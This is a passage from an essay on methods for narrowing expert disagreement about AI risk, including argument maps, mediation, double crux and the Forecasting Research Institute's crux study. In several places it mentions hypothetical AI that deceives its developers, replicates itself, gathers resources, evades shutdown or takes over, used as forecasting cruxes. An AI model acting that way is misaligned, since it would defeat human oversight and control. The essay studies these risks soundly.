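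Mapping can also get in the way of conversation. In *On online collaboration and construction of shared knowledge*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2016) asked people to discuss and predict the price of a commodity using either an ordinary forum, an argument map, or a map that also showed what other users were doing. Collaboration got worse as the researchers took away conversation and social cues. A map gives people less room than a forum to ask what someone meant, because they contribute mostly by adding boxes. That is a serious drawback in a dispute where people use the same terms differently.

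In theory, the right kind of map should moderate opinions. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked Americans to explain step by step how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterward, participants rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their position did not have this moderating effect. If this finding is right, a causal chain like the one in the table should moderate people's opinions more than a tree of reasons.

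The moderating effect has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with 1,054 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain how they work, but their positions were no less extreme. Experts on AI risk may not even become less confident in their understanding, since many of them have been explaining their views in detail for years.

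The main argument for using maps is therefore that they may help people understand each other. A map plausibly helps people see where they disagree, but direct tests with opposed experts are hard to find.

### Maps of the AI-risk debate

The simplest map of the debate, AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, is a table that matches similar claims from 14 papers, blog posts and other documents that use different terms. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, warns that the matches are inexact. A table like this can help readers who know one author's terms understand another's, but it doesn't show which claims depend on which.

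*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, 2019) draws those links in a diagram, connecting about 15 disputed questions to the scenarios and research approaches that different answers favor. One question is whether the first AI system to match people at nearly all economically relevant tasks will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Another is whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, leaving little time to correct mistakes. The arrows show evidence for or against a claim, not strict implication. Cottier and Shah left out premises that people in AI safety already accepted, which made the diagram more useful within that community but less useful for a dispute with outsiders.

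The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend the diagram and turn it into a working probabilistic model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded it for a year, and volunteers and grant-funded researchers continued the work afterward. David Manheim, one of its leaders, began publishing the results in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021).

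The model starts with analogies, such as human evolution, and with general assumptions about intelligence. These feed into estimates of when and how people might build highly capable AI, and of how fast it would then improve. Other parts cover whether training could produce systems with goals of their own and whether safety research could prevent this. The model ends in two kinds of failure. In one, an AI system or a coalition gains decisive power over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control. An arrow from one box to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes it.

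The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and run the model many times with values drawn from their answers. Users could have replaced any expert's number with their own to see how the result changed. The same substitutions could be used to estimate the value of information of each question. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first software version that can take such numbers.

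Getting the numbers proved harder. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post in Manheim's series, explains that asking experts when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if they understand the term differently or reject the concept. The team therefore turned to pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which an interviewer asks an expert to group cards with terms on them and then explain the groupings. When the post appeared, the team had tried this only on its own members. It hoped to include outside experts if readers responded well, but the 2022 report seems to be the project's last major publication.

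The project has most clearly influenced later modelers. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a thesis that builds on MTAIR, uses language models to draw such maps from written arguments. There is little sign that sceptics and worried experts used the MTAIR model to work through a disagreement, so its effect on the dispute remains untested.

### Upkeep, framing and worldviews

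*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the same thesis, estimates that formalizing one argument the way MTAIR did takes between 200 and 400 hours of expert time, though the figure is rough. A model of AI risk also has to be revised often, because new systems and new arguments keep appearing. Volunteers have little reason to keep revising a map that few people use.

The person who draws an argument map also chooses which parts of the dispute it covers. A reader of Cottier and Shah's diagram complained that it covered only technical questions and left out whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah had argued that they probably would be, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. A respondent speaking for the diagram agreed that the question was a real crux. Space also limits what a map can include. The same respondent thought another possible link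 was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

The wording of a question can also exclude people. The MTAIR team gives the example of asking whether training will produce "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that are themselves optimizers with their own objectives. Researchers disagree about the definition, and people who aren't already worried about the problem often can't give a useful answer, so the results would come mostly from people who are. A mediator could reduce this bias by having a sceptic and a worried expert draft the questions together.

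Worldviews are the hardest thing to fit into a map. The MTAIR team distinguishes disagreements about numbers from disagreements about structure. Two people who expect superintelligence in different decades can put different numbers in the same box, but someone who thinks AI will be safe by default and someone who thinks almost no possible AI would be safe may need different boxes. Analytica, the software MTAIR used, handles calculations well but represents conflicting models poorly, so comparing two worldviews means building two models.

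Many sceptics differ from people worried about AI risk in distrusting long chains of argument. This distrust is an objection to the whole map and has no obvious place inside it. The MTAIR team planned to add what it called "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasting, which would lower confidence in all of the model's conclusions. Sceptics could then record their distrust in the map, but the two sides would disagree about how much to lower confidence, and the rest of the map would not help them decide.

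*Sketching the vision of the Web of Debates* (Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues, 2023) notes that real debates depend on unspoken common knowledge and on appeals to authority, emotion and peer pressure, which formal models of argument capture poorly. A map drawn from published papers will miss most of this. Pile sorting could bring some of it out, because the interviewer can ask why an expert put two cards together and whether other people would agree. The MTAIR team had not worked out how to present what it learned from pile sorting, except through long discussion.

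## Human mediators and facilitated discussion

Conversation can reveal assumptions that an argument map omits, but it can also go in circles or push people further apart. A mediator is supposed to prevent this, and studies of court mediation give some idea of which techniques help. However, these studies measure whether people settle and how they feel about each other, not whether their beliefs become more accurate.

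### What a mediator does

Suppose a mediator is working with two AI researchers, one who wants governments to halt the training of more capable systems and one who opposes any new regulation. The mediator first sets an agenda, perhaps putting forecasts before policies because the policy dispute may depend on the forecasts. The mediator then restates each researcher's view and revises it until that researcher accepts the wording. This is slow, but it stops each researcher from attacking views the other doesn't hold.

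The mediator can also hold a caucus, a private exchange with one side, where the opponent of regulation might admit worries that would be awkward to voice in front of colleagues.

Mediators also try to separate positions from interests. A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the reason they demand it. The researcher who wants a halt may mainly want time to test new systems. The other may fear that only the largest companies could afford to comply with regulation. Mandatory tests, with public money to help small developers pay, might satisfy both interests even though neither researcher asked for them. The mediator can propose such terms or ask the researchers to come up with their own.

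### Evidence from the courts

Lorig Charkoudian, who ran a network of community mediation centers in Maryland, led two studies of what mediators in the state's courts do. Observers sat in on sessions and recorded how much each mediator used each type of technique. Participants answered questions before and after their session, and again some months later.

The first study, the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), covered 116 small-claims cases, of which 49% ended in agreement. Asking participants for their own solutions was the only technique associated with more agreements. Participants whose mediators did this more were also more likely to say they had understood each other, and less likely to return to court within a year to enforce the result. Mediators who pushed their own opinions and solutions had no measurable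 effect on the day of mediation, but their participants were less satisfied with the outcome months later.

The second study, the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), looked at parents in custody disputes. When mediators spent more time reflecting back the parents' feelings and interests, parents were more likely to say that the other parent had listened, and six months later they had become more willing to consider the other's perspective. But they were less likely to reach an agreement, unless the mediator also asked them for solutions. Mutual understanding can therefore improve without making agreement on a text more likely.

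Directive mediators did worse. They set rules for behavior, explained one parent's position to the other, gave opinions and took sides. Parents trusted them less and later filed more adversarial motions in court. The study can't show which of these habits was responsible, but a mediator who explains a view to the other side without first restating it to the person who holds it may pass on a mistake that person would have corrected.

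Caucusing had mixed results. The more time parents spent in caucus, the more they felt that the mediator respected them and was impartial, but the less they believed they could work with the other parent. In the small-claims cases, people who spent more time in caucus were more likely to feel that the mediator had pressured them and to return to court. Neither study found that caucusing affected the chance of agreement. A language model could easily hold long private conversations with every expert in a dispute, so it might gain their trust without increasing their trust in each other.

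These findings are correlations. Charkoudian adjusted for how hostile the participants were, but mediators may still have called a caucus because a session was going badly in ways she did not measure. She also tested several techniques against many outcomes, so a few of the links could be due to chance. In the small-claims study, only 114 of the 269 participants answered the later survey.

Neither study compared mediation with no mediation. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter made that comparison for small claims cases. They found that people who tried mediation or a similar process had better attitudes toward each other afterward than people who went straight to trial.

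A wider review gives less clear-cut results. An American Bar Association task force gathered 47 studies of mediators' techniques, and Wissler (2018) counts their findings in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*. In the table, "agreement" includes related outcomes, such as whether people later returned to court.

| Technique | Agreement: worse / no effect / better | Relationships and views of the process: worse / no effect / better |
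|---|---|---|
| Asking disputants for solutions | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| Addressing emotions and relationships | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 8 |
| Structuring the issues and agenda | 1 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Recommending, suggesting or evaluating | 2 / 21 / 19 | 8 / 12 / 7 |
| Pressing or directing | 5 / 14 / 11 | 6 / 6 / 1 |
| Caucusing during mediation | 1 / 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |

No technique worked every time. Asking for solutions worked most consistently, but only 11 findings cover it. Pressure produced agreement more often than it prevented it, but it often damaged relationships. The counts give weak and strong studies equal weight.

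Private caucuses before the mediation helped when the mediator used them to build trust, but were useless or harmful when the mediator used them to push for a settlement. This suggests that a mediator in a dispute about AI risk should first meet each expert alone to learn their view, and save any proposals for later.

### From bargaining to questions of fact

A landlord who claims $1,000 from a tenant who offers nothing may settle for $500, and both may be glad to avoid a trial. But if one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and another puts it at 1%, there is no reason to think the midpoint is right. The midpoint also depends on how it is measured. It is 13% in percentage points but 5% by ratio, since 5% is five times the lower estimate and a fifth of the higher one.

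Averaging can still be a good way to forecast, but a mediator can calculate an average without asking anyone to concede. If the experts instead reach 13% by bargaining, the figure will partly reflect who was more stubborn.

Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, distinguishes three purposes of argument: improving people's knowledge, building consensus and managing conflict. In her account, people are adversaries when they pursue interests that cannot both be satisfied. Two experts who wanted only the right answer would not be adversaries, however far apart their estimates were. But experts also have reputations, funding and favored policies to protect, so most disputes about AI risk probably mix a shared search for the truth with some real conflict. Dutilh Novaes warns that when interests clash, removing the signs of conflict from an argument only hides the conflict.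 A mediator who makes everyone sound agreeable could hide conflict in this way.

Restating each side's view should also work well in factual disputes, because people can't answer an argument they have misunderstood. A mediator can ask what evidence would settle the question instead of asking for solutions, and look for the reasons behind a probability estimate instead of the interests behind a position. Proposing terms can help two camps write a policy recommendation, but it suits factual disputes poorly, because a mediator who proposes a probability is only adding another forecast.

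### When discussion makes views more extreme

Discussion can make the views of like-minded people more extreme, an effect called group polarization. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

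One common explanation is that people want the group's approval and avoid disagreeing with it. The other is that a like-minded group hears mostly arguments for one side. Suppose five worried AI researchers each know three reasons for concern that the others haven't heard, while all five know the same single reason for reassurance. Each starts the discussion with three reasons for concern and leaves with 15, but still has only one for reassurance. All of them could reasonably become more worried, even if a sceptic outside the group knows 15 reasons for reassurance that none of them has heard.

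*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later account of the experiment, reports that views within each group also became more alike, and that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme. So the participants were not just changing what they said in front of their neighbors. This matters for Delphi, because anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but does not balance the arguments.

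Deliberative polls have produced very different results. The political scientist James Fishkin designed these events, in which a cross-section of the public reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups with a facilitator, and questions experts from opposing sides. Participants answer the same private questionnaire before and after.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analyzed 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs. They scored opinions from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. A group whose average moved from 0.70 to 0.75 would count as polarizing, and one that moved from 0.70 to 0.65 as moderating. They also measured whether the spread of opinion within each group shrank, and whether groups moved toward the views of their male, better-educated or richer members. None of these changes was routine or strong. On average, opinions within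 groups became very slightly more alike, and the groups became very slightly more moderate.

Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure would have produced all three effects, so their absence suggests that people were mostly weighing the merits. This inference is plausible but indirect, because pressure in one direction and good arguments in the other could cancel out. Fishkin also co-wrote the paper. Still, Sunstein (2000), who did much to draw attention to group polarization, had already granted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants see materials on each issue.

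Participants can change their minds without becoming polarized. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one deliberative poll, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and the discussions gave them evidence that undocumented immigrants have low crime rates and pay significant taxes. Experts on AI risk are less likely to lack such basic facts, so a mediator would probably produce smaller changes.

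The Colorado groups were like-minded and tried to reach a joint decision, whereas the deliberative polls mixed people with different views, gave them arguments from both sides, provided a facilitator and did not ask for agreement. This comparison doesn't show which condition matters most, but a mediator in the AI dispute could copy all of the polls' conditions. The 2022 tournament met only some of them, since it had no facilitator and began its discussions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. (The institute's later adversarial collaboration did use facilitators.) There is little sign that the separate teams polarized the experts, whose median estimate of extinction risk fell over the tournament.

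### Double crux

Even in a well-run discussion, people can spend hours on points that wouldn't change anyone's mind. The double crux method tries to avoid this by having two people look for a crux they share. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, which introduced a chatbot for running such conversations, describes the goal as finding a claim that would change one person's belief if true and the other's if false. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, taught the method at its workshops.

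Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 2%. Their conversation could go like this:

1. They define the event and the period, so that they are arguing about the same thing.
2. Each lists what would change their mind. The worried expert's list includes reliable ways to detect a deceptive AI system, a treaty limiting AI development, and evidence that automating AI research would speed it up only slightly. The sceptic's list includes an AI system that deceives its developers for months, companies giving AI control of critical infrastructure, and evidence that automation would make AI research many times faster.
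3. They compare lists and find a shared item, the effect of automation on the speed of AI research.
4. They test it by asking where each estimate would go if they knew the answer. If one of the estimates would barely move, they go back to the lists.
5. They ask why they expect different answers, and either look for evidence or search for a crux beneath this one.

These invented figures show what they might find at the fourth step:

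| | Estimate now | Chance that automation makes research many times faster | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 20% | 75% | 24% | 8% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Gap | 18 points | 55 points | 18 points | 7 points |

Whether automation would make research much faster is a crux for both experts, because the sceptic's estimate would triple if it did and the worried expert's would fall by more than half if it didn't. Yet learning the answer might not bring them together. If research does speed up, both estimates rise and the gap stays at 18 points, although the worried expert's estimate drops from ten times the sceptic's to four times. If the conversation instead led both experts to put the chance of a speedup at 50%, their estimates would be 16% and 3.5%, so most of the gap would remain even though they had found out why they disagree.

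Some people have no single crux because their belief rests on many weak reasons. Suppose an expert starts from a 1% chance of catastrophe and then accepts eight independent reasons for concern, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The estimate rises to about 21%. Refuting any one of the reasons lowers it only to about 15%, and an opponent would have to refute four to get it below 5%. An expert like this may look stubborn in a double crux conversation even though their reasoning is sound. A mediator would do better to go through the reasons in turn and track how each one changes the estimate.

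Other cruxes can't be checked in time. Two experts might agree that their disagreement depends on whether an AI system far more capable than people would keep the goals its developers intended. Nobody can test this before such a system exists, and the experts may disagree about how much tests on weaker systems show. They can look for an earlier sign that both would accept as evidence, but it will usually be weaker evidence about the main question.

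*Announcing the Double Crux Bot* recommends the method for people who are building something together and disagree about how to do it. It warns that the bot is less useful for conflicts of interest, personal values, and deeply technical or highly abstract topics. The dispute over AI risk involves all of these. The post also notes that conversations can become emotional, and that a facilitator helps but is hard to find outside the workshops.

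### Long dialogues about AI risk

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for decades, began publishing a series of long conversations about AI risk. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated by text chat with several researchers, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Nate Soares mediated between Yudkowsky and Ngo, and he and Ngo wrote running summaries that the others could correct. Such summaries are a good way to restate views, but Soares was hardly a neutral mediator, since he ran MIRI and shared Yudkowsky's pessimism.

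Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually enough for people to see it coming, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. They struggled to find a near-term event on which their forecasts differed, but eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. An AI reached that level in July 2025. If Yudkowsky's view made this result twice as likely as Christiano's did, someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky's. The result is evidence about the pace of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Neither man gave up his broader view during the conversations.

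A more recent attempt produced a joint text. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop, where they and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

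Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both camps, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, sets out 11 points of agreement. Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI", which the writers define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

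The *AI 2027* team conceded that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is near. They agreed that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that high scores on tests of AI ability overstate a system's practical usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They accepted that AI could soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests, though they doubt that this would make the experts' jobs easy to automate. A footnote quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

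Both camps also wanted independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that current systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

This is a clear case of agreement on a text, and it probably improved mutual understanding, but there is little sign that it brought estimates closer together. Three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI since April, from 2028 to 2030, 2031 to 2035, and 2031 to 2033, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model.

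Some of the agreement also came from splitting the question into parts. The camps agree about the world before strong AGI and about what its early arrival would mean, but disagree about whether it will arrive early. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it will require slow feedback from the real world, while *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will get around that limit. The two sides also disagree about what would keep strong AGI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in outside controls, which *AI 2027* predicts will fail against systems much more capable than people.

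Both sides have described how deep these differences are. A guide in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* explains why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start instead from goals the camps might share, such as preserving people's ability to make meaningful choices and keeping rival powers stable.

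The failed search at the workshop fits the 2022 tournament, where the most and least worried participants made similar short-run forecasts. It suggests that the cruxes lie further ahead, or in how people interpret events that both sides expect. A side can also check its own predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* team, estimated that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the team's scenario. But a rival camp that expects rapid progress on tests and slow change in the economy may not see that as evidence against its view. One reader of the joint statement asked which observable evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement did not answer that, though its authors said they were working together on measures that would show which of the two futures was arriving.

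## Measuring cruxes in a dispute between AI-risk sceptics and concerned experts

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which near-term evidence would most change people's minds about AI risk. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks, with mediators to help. Answering the best question they found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Part of the explanation is mathematical. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each side could state the other's case fairly well.

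### Adversarial collaboration

The institute called its project an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement, collect it together, and publish the results jointly whichever side they favor (Parker, 2024, *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it out of frustration with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the findings that suited them. Psychologists have used it to study gender bias in science, and neuroscientists have used it to test rival theories of consciousness. More recently, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues added AI to the process in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

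Opponents seldom convert each other through adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had tried it. When asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which is progress even if nobody gave up a theory.

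Nobody can yet collect the evidence that would settle a dispute about the year 2100. The institute therefore asked participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and to state in advance how those answers would change their estimates.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a peer-reviewed paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

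The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and stood out for their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the initial gap between them can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

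The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

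Participants argued in an online forum, where facilitators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Institute staff mediated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

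| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but not much of that can be attributed to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to pay attention. One of the other three had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, one now expected some of the bad outcomes to be takeovers instead of catastrophes, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised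 their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't move as a group in either direction.

The two groups also disagreed about disasters that some people would survive. When the institute asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic gave 1%.

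Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: that the sides had not engaged with each other's arguments, that they disagreed about what would happen by 2030, that they disagreed about the longer run, and that their worldviews differed in ways that go beyond AI.

### Whether the sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote that, according to the sceptics, extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and people will probably manage to control dangerous systems. In both groups' lists, the case for concern was that AI is progressing quickly, nobody knows how to align it with human values, and competition makes developers careless. Both also cited instrumental convergence,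 the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being switched off.

The match was not perfect. Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to list precaution, the idea that people should guard against extreme dangers even when they are unlikely, as one of the best arguments for concern. Sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. This was not a main theme in concerned participants' summaries of the sceptics' case, though a few mentioned delays in putting AI to use. The omission matters because timing was one of the largest differences between the groups.

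Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers judged the match themselves, and a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Still, people who could state each other's main arguments remained more than a hundredfold apart, so the study is a good example of people understanding each other without converging.

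### Value of information

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants answered 33 of these in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour. To compare the questions, the researchers needed a way to measure how good a crux is.

Value of information is how much a person can expect the answer to a question to reduce their uncertainty about the main question. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is

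H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at 50%, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If c is the probability that the answer is yes, and the person's estimate would become a after a yes and b after a no, then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(a) + (1 − c) × H(b)].

The present estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the two later ones, so p = c × a + (1 − c) × b. Someone who expects to be more worried on average after hearing the answer should be more worried already. To save time, the researchers asked participants only for p, c and a, and used this rule to calculate b.

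Their example of a good crux for a concerned participant works out as follows:

| | Probability | Estimate of catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| The answer is yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.34 bits |
| The answer is no | 80% | 29.7% | 0.88 bits |

The expected entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.77 bits. The value of information is therefore about 0.04 bits out of a possible 0.81, or 5% of what the participant would learn from an infallible oracle. A no would actually leave this person less certain than before, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is. (The researchers use logarithms to base 10, which changes the units but not the percentages.)

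A sceptic who starts at 1% has much less uncertainty to remove. If a crux has a 20% chance of a yes, and would move this person to 3.37% on a yes or 0.41% on a no, it is worth only 0.0075 bits, but that is about 9% of the maximum. These two examples are close to the study's results, in which the median value of each participant's best question was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Both figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best result from more than 30 rough forecasts favours results that were inflated by error.

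The table shows how informative some of the leading questions were for the median person in each group.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: share of maximum | Sceptics: share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | Under 0.01% |
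| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Leading superforecasters give at least 90% to a technology capable of causing extinction existing by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. A sceptic may reason that if superforecasters became worried, they must have seen good evidence. But such a crux is of little use to a mediator, because it doesn't identify the evidence.

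Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year through 2030, and another was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Poor wording may explain some of these results. Both sides considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of it changed nobody's estimate much, apparently because some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

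The answers may also be unreliable. One question asked what participants would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37%. When the institute asked again and gave them an hour, the median was 17%, which meant the disasters would now lower their estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often predicted that specific policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the policy response to AI.

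### Value of discrimination

Two people can learn a great deal from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement. Value of discrimination is how much they can expect the answer to change the gap between their views. In the study, a positive value means they should expect the gap to shrink.

To calculate it, the researchers first need to measure the gap. They ask how much each person would gain in forecasting score by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. (The score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens.) For estimates p and q, the two gains add up to

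(p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))].

The measure of the gap between two people's estimates treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as larger than the difference between 15% and 15.9%. The researchers also need a single probability for the crux, which the two people may disagree about. They use the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which turns estimates of 15% and 31.5% into about 22%. The value of discrimination is the current gap minus the expected gap after the crux is resolved.

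If two people give a crux the same probability, they can't expect it to bring them closer. The proof is short and works with the plain gap in percentage points. Let the two people put the risk at p and q, and let both give the crux probability c. Their estimates will be p₁ and q₁ after a yes, or p₀ and q₀ after a no. Each person's later estimates average out to their present one:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

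q = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p − q = c × (p₁ − q₁) + (1 − c) × (p₀ − q₀).

The absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, so

|p − q| ≤ c × |p₁ − q₁| + (1 − c) × |p₀ − q₀|.

The left side is the current gap and the right side is the expected gap after the answer is known, so the expected gap can't be smaller than the current one. The researchers' logarithmic measure has the same property. A crux can reduce the expected gap only if people disagree about how likely it is.

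A concerned expert might put the risk at 35% if the answer to a crux is yes and 5% if it is no, while a sceptic might put it at 10% and 0.1%. If both think there is a 50% chance of a yes, their present estimates are 20% and about 5%, a gap of 15 points. A yes would widen the gap to 25 points and a no would narrow it to about 5, so the average is still 15. Both would learn a lot from the answer, and it might make both more accurate, but they shouldn't expect to converge.

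Now suppose the concerned expert gives the crux a 60% chance of being true and the sceptic gives it 10%. Their current estimates are 23% and about 1%, a gap of 22 points. As before, the gap will be 25 points if the crux turns out to be true and 5 if it turns out to be false. If the crux has a 35% chance of being true, halfway between their two views, the expected gap is 0.35 × 25 + 0.65 × 5, or about 12 points, so learning the answer would on average close nearly half the gap.

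The expected gap once the crux is resolved is about 17 points using the concerned expert's probability for the crux and about 7 using the sceptic's. Both expect the gap to narrow, but each expects the other's estimate to move, because nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to go up or down. If the crux were more than about 85% likely, learning the answer would widen the gap on average.

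### Why the best crux closed only about 5% of the gap

The strongest crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that advanced AI models can devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to narrow their disagreement more than any other question about 2030.

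Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, to whom they give the aliases Blake and Yael.

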